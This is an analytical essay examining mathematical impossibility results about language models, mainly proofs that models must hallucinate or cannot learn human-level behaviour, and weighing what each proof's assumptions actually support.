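The example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, does not require more computation than a single pass. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so a pass performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications and the pass takes at least 400 million × d operations. If the matrices are in a file instead, the agent needs a tool to read them, and a similar tool could multiply them.

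The paper also treats the running time of a familiar algorithm as the minimum for the problem. It lists finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points (APSP) among the tasks that need cubic time, but the refutation of the APSP hypothesis has shown that this task does not need cubic time.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, we can choose a random list of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If C is wrong, each test has at least an even chance of revealing it, so 20 tests would miss the error less than once in a million. Sikka and Sikka's travelling-salesman example is stronger, because nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a tour is the shortest possible,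 but that difficulty affects ordinary programs and people as well.

Counting operations can even understate the limit on a single pass. Following the cups takes only one step per swap, far fewer than N² × d, but a single pass probably cannot do it for long lists of swaps. A single pass is limited in how many steps it can do one after another, and writing out steps raises that number.

Sikka and Sikka consider this reply but doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, escape the limit. Their first reason is that each pass still performs the same amount of computation. This is not decisive, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that many limited passes can together solve any problem in P. Their second reason is that models can generate far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This is a sound point about some tasks, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs,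 which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that has to write them all out may exhaust its token budget. But that budget is a practical limit that engineers can raise, and it does not follow from the time-hierarchy theorem.

The paper says that several models working together can achieve more than one model can alone. After *Wired* featured it, the claim spread in a stronger form, including in Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The article also quotes Vishal Sikka's clarification that the limit applies to "a pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". An agent that writes a program and runs it already has such a component. *'AI super-users seeing productivity gains'* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Sikka described how one person with AI coding tools had rebuilt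 in two weeks an online service that had taken 15 engineers nine months.

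## When is an impossibility result too general to say anything about AI?

An impossibility result has vacuous generality if it covers so wide a class that it does not distinguish AI from anything else in the class. For example, a theorem about every computer program applies to a pocket calculator as well as to AI. Such a theorem looks like a firmer limit on AI than a limit on a single pass of a model, because engineers cannot redesign a system to avoid it. They can get around the single-pass limit by letting the model make many passes, but any redesigned system is still a program.

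### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave an influential proof of this kind in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that gives a definite output for every input. A "ground truth" function assigns exactly one correct answer to each question, and a model hallucinates if it answers even one question differently.

Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

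| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal: model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2 and model 3's answer to question 3. Each model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

The same construction works for an infinite list of models if a program can generate the list. We find the correct answer to question 500 by running model 500 on it and reversing the model's answer. A computer can follow this procedure, so the constructed truth is computable. Xu and colleagues list every stage of a model's training as a separate entry, so more training does not help. They also note that all current language models run in polynomial time. A program can list all polynomial-time programs,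 so there is a single computable truth that every current model gets wrong on at least one question.

A further proof shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. If an answer can be any text, the correct answer to question 3 can be chosen to differ from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answer to question 500 can be chosen to differ from those of the first 500 models. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and on every later question.

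Mohsin and colleagues prove the infinite version in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, but their proof contains a slip. They match question k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so their construction guarantees only one error per model. The theorem is still true, and the proof is easy to repair by matching successive questions with model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so that each model is matched with infinitely many questions.

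### Putting something else in the model's place

One way to check whether a theorem is too general is to replace "language model" in it with the name of something else and see whether the conclusion still follows.

A calculator computes a function from keystrokes to displays, so the diagonal argument yields a "truth" that it gets wrong. We judge calculators by actual arithmetic, and therefore don't conclude that they must hallucinate. The constructed truth can be very different from arithmetic. In the infinite version of the argument, the first model on the list is wrong about every question, so if it answers "4" to 2 + 2, the constructed answer must be something other than 4.

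The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but not that the model gets the actual truth wrong. For every computable truth, the program that computes it gets everything right. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to the actual truth by arguing that their formal world is "a part of the real world". But in the real world 2 + 2 is always 4, whatever a model answers. Their conclusion is better supported when they limit it to models used as "general problem solvers", which would have to learn any computable function from examples, much more than most users need.

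A database also fails the test, which matters for the practical advice people draw from the theorem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models need external aids, such as document retrieval, and human intervention. Xu and colleagues recommend similar aids. They note that their theorem about individual models assumes a model learns only from sample questions and answers, so it does not cover a model that consults a database. But a model and a fixed database together form a single program, and we can construct a truth that that program also gets wrong. Retrieval can reduce errors because databases contain accurate information, but the diagonal argument is not a reason to prefer retrieval to better training.

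The argument also applies to people if human thought is computable and a person gives a definite answer to every question. Even if thought is not computable, someone who must answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?" will be wrong either way. A human supervisor therefore cannot be right about everything either.

### A truth that nobody constructed

The objection about constructed truths doesn't apply to the halting problem, because mathematics alone determines whether a program stops. Mohsin and colleagues prove that any model that gives a yes-or-no answer to every halting question is wrong on infinitely many of them. Suppose such a model were wrong on only ten. We could put the ten corrections in a table, check the table first and use the model for everything else. This combined program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

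They add that users ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will end. This makes the result more relevant than one about an invented truth, but it still applies to every program that always answers yes or no.

The halting theorem also assumes that the model must always answer. A program could run the code for a million steps, reply "it stops" if the code stops in that time, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never make a false statement about halting, though it would often be unhelpful. The theorem therefore rules out a model that always answers and is always right, but not one that avoids false statements by declining to answer.

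Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct answer. They reply that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true, but again it only shows that the model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers, which may not be the actual set.

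The diagonal theorem does not identify which everyday questions a model will get wrong, or how many. Xu and colleagues use complexity theory to find problems on which models are likely to fail. One example is Presburger arithmetic, the set of statements about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison. A program can decide whether any such statement is true, but in the worst case the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), where n is the length of the statement and c is a positive constant, so no model that runs in exponential time can be right about all of them. This result is more informative than the diagonal theorem because it distinguishes faster programs from slower ones, but it does not distinguish language models from other programs of the same speed.

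Many familiar hallucinations, such as an invented reference or a wrong date of birth, do not involve difficult computations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain errors on problems a model has the computing power to solve.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang reply to the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They point out that infinitely many errors can have a very low total probability. For example, suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads. There are infinitely many possible numbers of tosses above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 is about one in a million.

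They prove that a learning method exists that can make the probability of hallucination as low as we like, even if no program can compute the truth. The proof has several conditions:

- The training questions come from the same source as the users' questions, and each is drawn independently.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (The argument would also work, they say, if the most common answer to each question were acceptable.)
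- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, developers also need some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

The method in the proof is rote memorisation. It stores every question and answer in a table, looks up each new question, and returns a blank if the question is missing. With enough data, the table contains almost every question users are likely to ask.

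The amount of data needed can be enormous, since 26 letters and a space form about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable if we assume nothing about the truth, because in the worst case no method does much better than memorising. They do not think real models need this much data, since natural language has patterns that models can use. They aimed to refute the practical reading of the diagonal theorem without assumptions its defenders could reject.

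They succeed in that aim. A model can make infinitely many errors and still almost never make one in use, so the theorem cannot explain why a particular chatbot is unreliable. But their own result is just as general, since its definition of a language model includes lookup tables, and it does not show that a model with a negligible error rate can be built. They attribute any practical problem with hallucinations to the data or the algorithm. That conclusion is of little practical use if the missing data would need more storage than exists, or if users' questions change after training.

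### No free lunch

Suzuki and colleagues' proof that so much data is necessary relies on a no-free-lunch theorem. People often read such theorems as showing that no learning algorithm is better than any other. David Wolpert published the best-known versions in the 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a three-day example. Each morning, we predict whether our oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous days. One rule predicts the previous day's outcome, and another predicts the opposite outcome. Both predict T on the first day.

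| What happens | Errors by "same as yesterday" | Errors by "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible rules is perfect in one case, makes one error in three, makes two errors in three and is always wrong in one. This is because whatever a rule predicts on a given morning will be right in half of the remaining cases and wrong in the other half.

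Wolpert interpreted his results as showing that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats every sequence as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, even after a hundred tasty breakfasts, the chance of another would be 50 per cent. Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers a particular algorithm must show that the world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to justify his assumption of equal likelihood and has not done so.

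They defend the weaker claim that any rule that goes straight from data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. On the sequence NTN, for example, the first rule is wrong every day and the second is wrong only once. Such a rule must therefore favour some patterns over others.

Many standard learning methods take both data and what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model, which is a set of patterns that the user considers possible. For example, the earlier guarantee that 60 samples are enough to learn a pass mark relied on the assumption that a cut-off exists. Such guarantees hold whenever their assumptions are true, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't undermine them.

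These theorems also apply far beyond AI. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats scientists who choose hypotheses by fixed rules as learning algorithms, and concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's. Most of us trust good scientists anyway, because we think the world has regularities that their methods can find. Someone who trusts a trained AI system can give the same reply. The theorems do rule out a system that can learn anything without assumptions.

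### Is human-level AI too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more specific claim about AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would predict, but she doesn't have to succeed every time.

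They prove that this problem is intractable, and infer that human-level AI will not arrive in the next few decades. They prove it by reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, we receive strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. We know that either some small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to decide which is true.

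Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled strings instead of examples of human behaviour, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program beat guessing, we would know that a perfect one exists; otherwise, we would conclude that none does. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

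Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step that replaces human behaviour with arbitrary labelled strings. A method might learn from human data and fail on other data. The reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to succeed on any data a fast program could generate, and building a human-like AI doesn't require that.

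Guerzhoy supports this objection by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, which computers learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulas are easy, including all those with at most two entries in each bracket.

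In the original paper, van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because they gave her perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy replies that those conditions make her task easier, but requiring success on arbitrary data makes it harder, so it doesn't give a lower bound on the real task's difficulty.

A defender could also argue that human behaviour includes arbitrary computations. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the common assumption that a person with pen and paper could, in principle, compute anything computable. People could then produce data as hard to learn as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easy if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task may be unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He also doubts that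 people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than known ones for which code already exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that existing AI systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to believe. A random string of 100 letters is almost never something a person would say in reply to a question, whereas a chatbot's reply often is. They cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behave differently from people, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than chance. The theorem itself concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no finite set of tests could refute it, and we cannot infer from it how well a particular system performs now.

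Guerzhoy thinks a successful proof that human-level AI is not learnable would need to define "human-like" behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods that suit human data especially well. Convolutional neural networks, for example, succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable.

### What a general theorem can refute

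General theorems are useful against equally general claims. Mohsin and colleagues describe a widespread belief that "scale itself can indefinitely extend intelligence" and that every failure is an engineering problem. If a company promised that a large enough model would answer every question correctly, the halting theorem would show that the promise was false. A larger model is still a program, and so is a group of models that vote on each answer or a model that checks another model's work. Similarly, Xu and colleagues point out that adding layers to a polynomial-time model gives a larger polynomial-time model, which still cannot solve every problem that needs exponential time.

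A refutation based on the halting problem will outlast changes in technology, because no new architecture will let a computer solve that problem. However, the theorem can't help a hospital tell which of two models makes fewer mistakes, because both are programs and the theorem applies to all programs.

### Why more theorems of this kind add little

Mohsin and colleagues present their case through "three complementary lenses": computability, uncomputability and statistical learnability. The first two are closely related, because the first uses the diagonal argument directly and the second relies on the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable by a diagonal argument. Suzuki and colleagues make the same observation about a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that derives hallucination from the halting problem. Arguments that use Rice's theorem against alignment belong to this family too,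 since the theorem's standard proof is a reduction from the halting problem.

Sharing a technique is not a problem in itself, but these theorems also leave most of the same doubts unanswered. By Schupbach's standard, a new proof should rule out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. The halting version rules out one, by showing that the errors do not depend on an invented truth. Another proof based on the halting problem would only repeat this. However many such proofs we had, we still wouldn't know how often models err on ordinary questions, or whether they could avoid errors by declining to answer.

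A proof that uses different mathematics can raise the same doubts. Mohsin and colleagues include a counting argument, which does not use a diagonal, among their statistical limits. A test of a million yes-or-no questions has 2^1,000,000 possible answer keys, but fewer than 2^1,001 programs are at most 1,000 bits long, so those programs can match only a tiny fraction of the keys. But a small database has the same limitation, and almost all of the keys are patternless lists that no test of a real subject would have.

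The direct diagonal argument, the counting argument, the no-free-lunch theorems and van Rooij and colleagues' proof all allow the truth, or the data, to be almost anything. This shared assumption matters more than their differences in method. If the questions people ask have patterns that a model can learn, none of these results shows that the model must often get them wrong. Statistical and game-theoretic proofs about hallucination can add more if they make narrower assumptions about the data or the system and those assumptions are true of real models.

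## Do the proofs that language models must hallucinate concern the same thing?

The statistical and game-theoretic proofs about hallucination make narrower assumptions than the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, so their reaching a similar conclusion could be informative. But the conclusions may be similar only in wording. The term "hallucination" is especially prone to definitional drift, in which one word stands for different formal properties in different proofs.

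In an example from Karpowicz, a user supplies documents about Australia's population and largest cities, then asks a model for the country's capital. The model answers "Canberra", which it learned in training. This answer is a hallucination if the word means a statement that the supplied documents don't support, but not if it means a false statement. If the model instead repeated a mistake in the documents, its answer would be supported but false.

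### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a result about pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to be helpful and accurate. The result covers arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich in which café last Tuesday, but not systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rules that determine them.

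The proof assumes ideal training data, in which every statement is true and each document contains at most one fact. Suppose the data consists of ten posts: four state fact A, four state fact B, one states C and one states D. Two of the ten posts, or 20 per cent, state a fact that appears only once. This share is an estimate of the chance that the next post from the same source will state a new fact. If one of the ten posts is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its fact appears in none of the other nine, because it would have to be the post about C or D. The estimate is rough for ten posts but very good for millions.

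If a language model is calibrated, as the risk scores in one of the fairness proofs had to be, then the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. If 20 per cent of new posts state facts that are missing from the training data, at least about 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output must be statements that were not in that data. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of the possible statements are false than true, so nearly all of that output is false.

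Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of once-only facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. If there are a million documents, 20 per cent of facts appear only once in them, and there are a million false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3 per cent of the time.

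The bound depends on the model being calibrated. A model that only repeats its training posts never states a falsehood in this setting. It gives no probability to the new facts that make up 20 per cent of real text, so its miscalibration is at least 20 per cent, and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated. The experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support this, since deliberately miscalibrating models made them hallucinate less. But the relation between the quantities in the bound varied too much across models for it to be an exact formula.

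The theorem also does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most articles appear several times in a large training set, on their authors' web pages and in indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that other causes, such as limited model capacity, may be responsible.

Their simplest bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Weaker versions allow some variation, but they provide little information if the facts follow strong patterns. For instance, if many people each eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and correctly describe unrecorded meals.

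Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true but drop calibration. They prove that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it produces any statements from outside its training data. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops saying anything new. More training data alone does not help either. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds had left that possibility open because it became uninformative for very large training sets.

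However, Das and Srivastava point out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A statement is a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, and otherwise it is a hallucination. This makes the result much less alarming than it sounds. If the source is Wikipedia, for example, a model hallucinates whenever it says something that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

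### Recognising a valid answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier bound to every kind of invalid output and allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Their proof is a reduction. Consider a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are randomly chosen errors. We can use any language model to sort them by accepting a statement only if the model would produce it with a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

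error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is invalid. The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often the statements that the test accepts appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with 365 possible birthdays, so 1,000 statements are true and 364,000 are false. Real text mentions everyone equally often, but the training data cover only 800 of them. In 80 per cent of its outputs, a calibrated model correctly states one of those 800 birthdays. In the other 20 per cent, it guesses among all the dates for the remaining 200 people. Each possible guess has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the test rejects all the guesses, including the 200 that are true. Those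 200 make up 20 per cent of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10 per cent. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 20 − 0.3, or 19.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 per cent, because one guess in 365 is right.

The reduction shows that a calibrated model cannot reliably generate valid text if it would be bad at recognising such text. Anything that causes misclassification therefore also causes invalid output. One cause is the lack of any pattern in the facts, as with birthdays, and another is a model that represents a pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. They treat this as a hallucination, although Kalai and Vempala had written that mistakes about systematic facts may not count as hallucinations.

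A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because the model is badly miscalibrated, which makes δ large. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the bound for calibrated models. But developers do not have to keep a model calibrated after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

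They attribute the survival of hallucination after further training largely to the way developers score models. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, the company rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. It compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
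|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks first. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

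### One problem in many wordings

Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from computability theory. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), they consider an AI that reasons consistently, giving the same answer however someone words a question. Their questions are mathematical problems containing numbers, and the same number can be described in many ways. If each problem has only one fixed wording, some AI can answer them all correctly. But an AI that tries to answer every wording consistently will make infinitely many mistakes, even on the same problems.

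A simplified example shows how wording can matter. Suppose we ask an AI whether a number is greater than zero. We can write a number directly, such as "0", or describe one with a program that prints a decimal point, then a 0 for each step a second program takes, then a 1 if the second program stops. The number described this way is zero exactly when the second program runs forever, so an AI that always answered correctly, however we described the number, would solve the halting problem.

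Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI that reasons consistently and never gives a wrong answer must be able to say "I don't know". They argue that modern AI lacks an "I don't know" function, their term for the rule that decides when to say it. The SimpleQA figures show that models can already decline to answer, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer. The paradox requires an AI that is correct every time it doesn't abstain, which is a much stricter standard.

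This result and Kalai and Vempala's bound cover almost entirely different questions. The paradox is about mathematical problems, whose answers follow from rules, and Kalai and Vempala exclude such problems. An oracle for the halting problem would answer the question about zero but would not supply the birthdays missing from the training data, while a complete register of birthdays would do the reverse. So the two results do not confirm each other, even though both involve unavoidable errors and point to abstention.

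### Failing to detect is different from making an error

Banerjee and colleagues also start from computability and logic. In Karpowicz's summary, they argue that language models must hallucinate because they cannot detect and eliminate all their own hallucinations. They appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete, and use the halting problem to argue that no general method for detecting hallucinations exists.

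The "therefore" is weak because even if no program can detect every falsehood that any model might produce, a particular model may produce none, such as one that only quotes a carefully checked reference book. Karpowicz himself comments that the argument is more about detecting hallucinations than about how models produce answers.

The word "incomplete" also changes meaning. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Adding one of these statements as an axiom still leaves others undecided. A data set that lacks a birthday is incomplete in a more ordinary sense, and adding the birthday fills that gap.

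### Karpowicz's three accounts

Karpowicz uses agreement among his own three results as evidence, so it matters especially whether they concern the same property. An early version of his paper claimed unconditionally that no language model can satisfy four requirements at once when a question requires combining knowledge. Its components must report their knowledge truthfully, their contributions must balance, they must reveal what is relevant, and the answer must be the best their knowledge allows. He described the proof as covering "three independent mathematical domains" and argued that the result did not depend on his theoretical choices.

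Karpowicz's opening example made this look less serious than it sounded. Suppose a model knows that two countries have held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but does not know the outcome. It could say exactly that. Karpowicz accepted that such a reply would be truthful and use the available knowledge, and objected only that people might find it unsatisfying.

The current version has separate theorems for the three settings, each with its own conditions.

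In the auction, a model's components compete to influence the answer, and payments measure how much each one contributes. Honest reporting must be every component's best strategy whatever the others report, and the payments must add up to zero. A theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont then implies that each payment has a prescribed part and an adjustable part, and that the adjustable part can depend only on the other components' reports.

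Suppose two components know the same relevant fact, and an answer that includes it is worth one point. The payments balance only if the adjustable parts add up to 0 when neither component reveals the fact and to 1 when at least one does. So if only the first component reveals it, the second's adjustable part must rise by 1, and vice versa. When both reveal it, both parts rise and the total is 2 instead of 1, so the payments cannot always balance. If the components knew different facts, an answer with both would be worth two points and the payments could balance.

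The obstacle in the auction is therefore a relevant fact that all the components share. With three components, it is not enough for each pair to share a fact. The obstacle also disappears if one of the possible answers expresses the whole relevant truth, or if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

In the second setting, the components give probabilities and the model averages them. Each component's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose two components gave this outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The averaged forecast is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.69, so the account is out of balance by 0.51. It would have balanced if both components had given it 0.5. The obstacle here is disagreement between the components, and the imbalance means only that the averaged forecast did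 better than the components did on average. People often average forecasts for this reason.

The third setting is the transformer. Each of its parts scores every possible next word. To get probabilities, the model adds up each word's scores, exponentiates the totals and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The logarithm of that sum is called the log-sum-exp. Karpowicz converts each part's scores into probabilities in the same way and adds up the parts' penalties. The total never equals the penalty of the whole model, whatever scores the parts give.

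For example, suppose a model has two parts, and each part gives equal scores to two words. Each part implies a probability of 0.5 for either word, and so does the whole model. The parts' penalties add up to 1.39 and the model's is 0.69, which leaves an imbalance of 0.69 although nothing in the model is overconfident. If we treat the two parts as one, the imbalance disappears and the model's output stays the same.

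Karpowicz works through a small model that correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". The imbalance is 5.56, of which 5.27 does not depend on any disagreement among the parts. The early version of the paper presented this kind of imbalance as a measurable signature of hallucination. The current version calls it "bookkeeping, not a verdict" and says it does not show whether an answer is true or supported by evidence.

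In all three theorems an account does not balance, but the accounts and conditions differ. The auction requires a shared fact, the averaged forecasts require a disagreement, and the transformer requires neither. Two components that share a fact and give it the same probability create an obstacle in the auction but not in the averaging. Karpowicz says that showing a common mechanism would require a representation theorem, which would derive all three accounts from one underlying structure. Logicians proved that their definitions of computability were equivalent, but nobody has proved a representation theorem for these three accounts.

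Without one, the recurrence is weak evidence of a structural limit, because Karpowicz chose the accounts and the transformer example shows how much the result can depend on that choice. In the early version, Karpowicz also cited Kalai and Vempala's bound as a complementary result, and wrote that the two results together showed hallucination arising from "multiple independent mathematical constraints". But their bound concerns how often a model makes statements that are not facts, whereas an unbalanced account can accompany a good answer.

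### From identifying a language to generating one

Changing the definition of success can even reverse the conclusion. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner who sees only valid examples from an unknown language and must eventually identify it. A language here is any set of strings, so it can be a set of numbers. Suppose the learner knows that the language contains either every whole number or every whole number except one.

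The learner will always have some numbers left to see, and any of them might be the one missing from the language. If the learner settles on "every number" and is wrong, no later example will reveal the mistake. A learner who keeps waiting for the missing number to become obvious will fail if the language contains every number. Gold proved that many collections of languages, including this one, cannot be identified from valid examples alone.

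In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the researchers behind the fairness results, set the learner an easier goal than identifying the language. As Das and Srivastava recount, the learner only has to reach a point after which every string it generates is new and belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible even where identification is not. In the example, the learner can keep naming larger numbers that it has not yet seen. At most one number is missing from the language, so the learner makes at most one mistake, although it never finds out whether it has already made one.

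This learner also skips most of the valid numbers. Later researchers, including Kalavasis and colleagues, required breadth, meaning that the learner must be able to produce the full range of valid strings. In the example, the numbers such a learner could produce, together with those it had seen, would reveal which number was missing and so identify the language, which is impossible. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the general finding, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or leave out some valid ones.

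The result therefore depends on the task, since identifying is impossible, generating is possible, and generating with breadth is impossible again. Changing the data can also reverse the result. Karpowicz reports that Karbasi and colleagues proved that a program cannot learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can if experts also supply labelled errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can eventually generate new strings without error, while Das and Srivastava prove that a model that outputs anything new almost certainly hallucinates. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what is unseen. In the number example, the learner is given the fact that at most one number is missing, so almost any new number is safe. Das and Srivastava assume that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any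 other. Real text contains both material that follows patterns, such as grammar, and material that mostly does not, such as what strangers ate for lunch.

### What the proofs support together

The main proofs differ in what they show to be unavoidable and in how a system can avoid it:

| Proof | What is unavoidable | Systems covered | Main assumption | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | An answer that differs from some possible truth | All programs that always give an output | The truth can be any computable function | Limit the possible truths |
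| Banerjee and colleagues | Hallucinations that the model cannot detect | Language models in general | Detection must work in every case | Check a limited range of answers |
| *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* | A wrong answer to a mathematical problem | Programs that answer every wording consistently | The program may not abstain | Say "I don't know" |
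| Kalai and Vempala | Statements that are not facts | Calibrated pretrained models | Unseen facts follow no strong pattern | Give up calibration |
| Das and Srivastava | Statements that the data source would not produce | Models that say anything new | Unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Repeat the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Invalid outputs | Roughly calibrated pretrained models | Valid and invalid outputs are hard to tell apart | Abstain when uncertain |
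| Karpowicz | An account that does not balance | Three idealised ways of combining components | A shared fact, a disagreement or a particular way of counting parts | Change the conditions or the account |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Invalid outputs or missing valid ones | Learners that see only valid examples | The language could be any of a broad class | Accept less variety |

These eight proofs do not all prove the same limit, because a model could avoid the property in one row and still have the property in another. For example, a database that repeats true statements word for word never hallucinates by Kalai and Vempala's definition, but Xu and colleagues can still construct a "truth" that it gets wrong.

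Several of the proofs support the more modest claim that a model forced to answer every question will sometimes be wrong. The proofs based on the halting problem show this for questions that no program can settle in general, and the statistical proofs show it for facts that the training data do not reveal. Because the two groups cover different questions, their agreement extends the case for abstention to more situations but does not make either part of the case much more certain. Neither part was in much doubt even without the proofs. For example, a guess at an unrecorded birthday is right only about once in 365 times.

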